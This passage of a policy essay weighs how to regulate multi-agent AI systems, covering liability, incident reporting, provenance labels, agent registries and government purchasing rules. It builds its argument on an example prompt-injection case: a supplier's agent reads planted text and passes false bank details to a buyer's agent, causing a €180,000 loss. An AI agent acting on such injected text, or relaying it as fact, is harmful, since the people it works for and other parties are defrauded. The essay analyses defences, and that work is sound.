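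Zenity's *RSA and DC Dispatches* (2026) explains the delay from a vendor's perspective, based on meetings with officials and technology companies. It says that governments hesitate to regulate before they understand the effects, that some see the EU's AI Act as a warning about unclear aims, and that officials do not yet know how their own agencies will use agents. Zenity would profit from a mandate, but these reasons are plausible.

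The EU is much more willing to regulate and has nearly the same gap, so reluctance to regulate cannot be the whole explanation. The EU has become somewhat less willing, too. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and the EU has since delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but those rules would not have covered the purchasing agent anyway. China's broad security duties and short reporting deadlines don't close the gap either. Three governments with very different politics have all left the handoff out of their rules, so the difficulty of deciding who controls it probably matters more than ideology.

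### Whether new law is needed

One view is that existing law is mostly enough, because companies are already liable for what their agents do. Mallah agrees on liability, but not on reporting or disclosure, and argues that American tort, consumer-protection and computer-fraud laws already make developers and deployers liable, so authorities need only confirm it. Companies would then invest in security, knowing that failure could cost them money. Mallah also supports the principle behind an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and stop companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid liability.

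A related technical argument is that the attacks are mostly familiar. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan writes that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain. If so, rules for software would cover many of them. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells software supply-chain security. His argument also does not apply to a false quote, which contains no software.

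Relying on the deployer does not settle who loses the €180,000, because the supplier and the buyer are both deployers and each answers for its own agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the allocation of liability for agents' acts "the open question of the decade". The law of agency, which makes people answerable for those who act on their behalf, does not fit neatly, because a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone.

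*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, suggests holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for missing logs and for actions beyond the agent's task, and an account holder for knowingly overriding a required warning. In the supplier example, however, both companies could have prevented the loss cheaply, and the paper acknowledges that its model does not produce a unique liability rule. A court could still divide the loss, but the companies would not know their shares in advance.

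Others want legal duties specific to agents. Mallah calls for mandatory incident reporting and component lists, arguing that companies have good reasons to keep quiet about failures. Zenity wants a statute with baseline requirements, which could begin as an amendment to the annual US defence bill.

Anthropic makes the best argument against acting now. Companies are still trying many ways to connect agents, so a rule that prescribed one could lock in a design that later proves worse. Some multi-agent designs also improve security by keeping untrusted text away from the agent with the most authority. TechNet, too, opposes "premature, overly prescriptive" requirements. Both have an interest in lighter rules, since Anthropic sells agents and TechNet represents companies that do.

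Waiting also has risks, because early designs become hard to replace. Zenity gives the example of early internet protocols that lacked authentication. A law can require a result and leave the design open, for example by giving a supplier one day to warn customers about a false quote. This approach answers Anthropic's objection fairly well for warnings and logs, but less well for rules on how agents should pass permissions to one another, because those designs are still unsettled.

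Many industry groups prefer voluntary standards. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank that read more than 80 comments to NIST, lists BSA, USTelecom and the Consumer Technology Association among those asking for flexible guidance. It adds that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. Courts may use them to judge negligence, governments may write them into purchasing rules, and insurers may require them. A company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage, while small developers would have to adapt. The Institute thinks this risk is limited for now because no company dominates the market for agent technology, but it considers agent identity the most likely source of a problem. Buyers benefit if standards become somewhat binding, because a standard that nobody enforces would not make suppliers more careful.

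Companies can also set security terms by contract. FPF recommends that these contracts include security obligations for AI models, notice of incidents and a right to audit the vendor. Such contracts need no new law, but they bind only those who sign them, and a small buyer has little power to demand an audit of a large supplier. Large customers could require their suppliers to impose the same terms on their own suppliers.

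*Delegation Rights* adds that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. That would provide money for victims, but insurers would struggle to set a price. Isolated incidents reveal little about how likely they are to happen again, as Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, points out in NIST's workshop programme.

### The proposals and who would pay

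The least burdensome proposal is a fixed limit outside the model. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Perplexity, the security vendors Elastic and CrowdStrike, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, all want at least one layer of ordinary software that enforces rules regardless of the model's output. Anthropic gives an example that fits the buyer: an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to pay arbitrary recipients. The buyer would mainly have to keep a list of approved accounts and accept some delay when a genuine supplier changed banks.

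**Provenance duties at handoffs** would put more of the burden on the sender. Several companies suggested versions to NIST. HAI.AI proposed signed messages and Cloudflare proposed cryptographic proof of provenance, and both companies offer related technology. Mallah proposes a mandatory list of an agent system's components, including third-party agents, with their origins and known weaknesses. None of these measures would necessarily have exposed the planted ticket.

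A more useful duty would require the sender to state where the important details in a message came from. The supplier would have to label its bank details as coming either from its own fixed records or from text its agent had read. It would have to pay for building and maintaining the labels, and might have to reveal something about its internal systems. Limiting the duty to details such as account numbers and delivery addresses would reduce both the expense and the disclosure.

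**Notice to downstream parties** would require the company that had just been attacked to keep a list of recipients and admit the problem to its customers. Recipients would have to check the warnings, some of which would be false. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend coordinating with affected parties, and FPF proposes putting notice into contracts. A legal duty would do more for customers who lack the bargaining power to obtain such a clause, but it would still need to require each recipient to pass the warning on.

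Proposals for a shared incident category differ mainly in who would have to report. Mallah wants a dedicated response team, perhaps within CISA, and short mandatory reports from organisations above a set level of capability or deployment. A high threshold would spare small firms, but it might exempt a small supplier whose agent had misled hundreds of buyers. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, also on NIST's programme, proposes a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting. Taxpayers would fund the database, and reporting companies would pay for the investigations. Turri compared AI incident reporting with that in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that AI records often rely on second-hand accounts and lack details of the systems involved.

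The contents of the form would matter as much as the threshold. To count attacks between agents, the form would have to record which agent first read the attacker's text, which agent acted on it, and whether both belonged to the same company. A new category only for agents that misbehave without an attacker would miss these attacks.

**Agent registries** have drawn the most open opposition. Mallah wants large model providers to require basic registration from customers who run autonomous agents. He also wants a way to verify an agent's identity, its underlying model, who controls it, and what it is allowed to do. The Technology Policy Institute notes that GoDaddy, which sells domain names, suggested a domain-based naming service for agents. TechNet objects to "pay to play" schemes that would shut out small developers and open-source projects. Anthropic fears that intermediaries would block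 or charge agents that identify themselves, which would reward those that stay anonymous.

Model providers would pay to run the registration Mallah describes, and would probably pass the cost on to the companies that deploy agents. A free public registry would remove much of TechNet's objection, but taxpayers would then pay for it. A registry would help most in a case like bob-p2p, where a person posed as an agent. It would not have helped the buyer, who already knew whose agent had sent the quote.

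Governments could also use their purchasing power. Mallah argues that minimum security requirements for agents bought by the US government would influence the whole market. Vendors would pay first but could recover some of the cost by charging the government more. The App Association, which represents small developers, told NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could exclude its members. Purchasing rules are quicker to adopt than a statute, but a later administration can remove them just as easily, as the attestation duty after SolarWinds shows.
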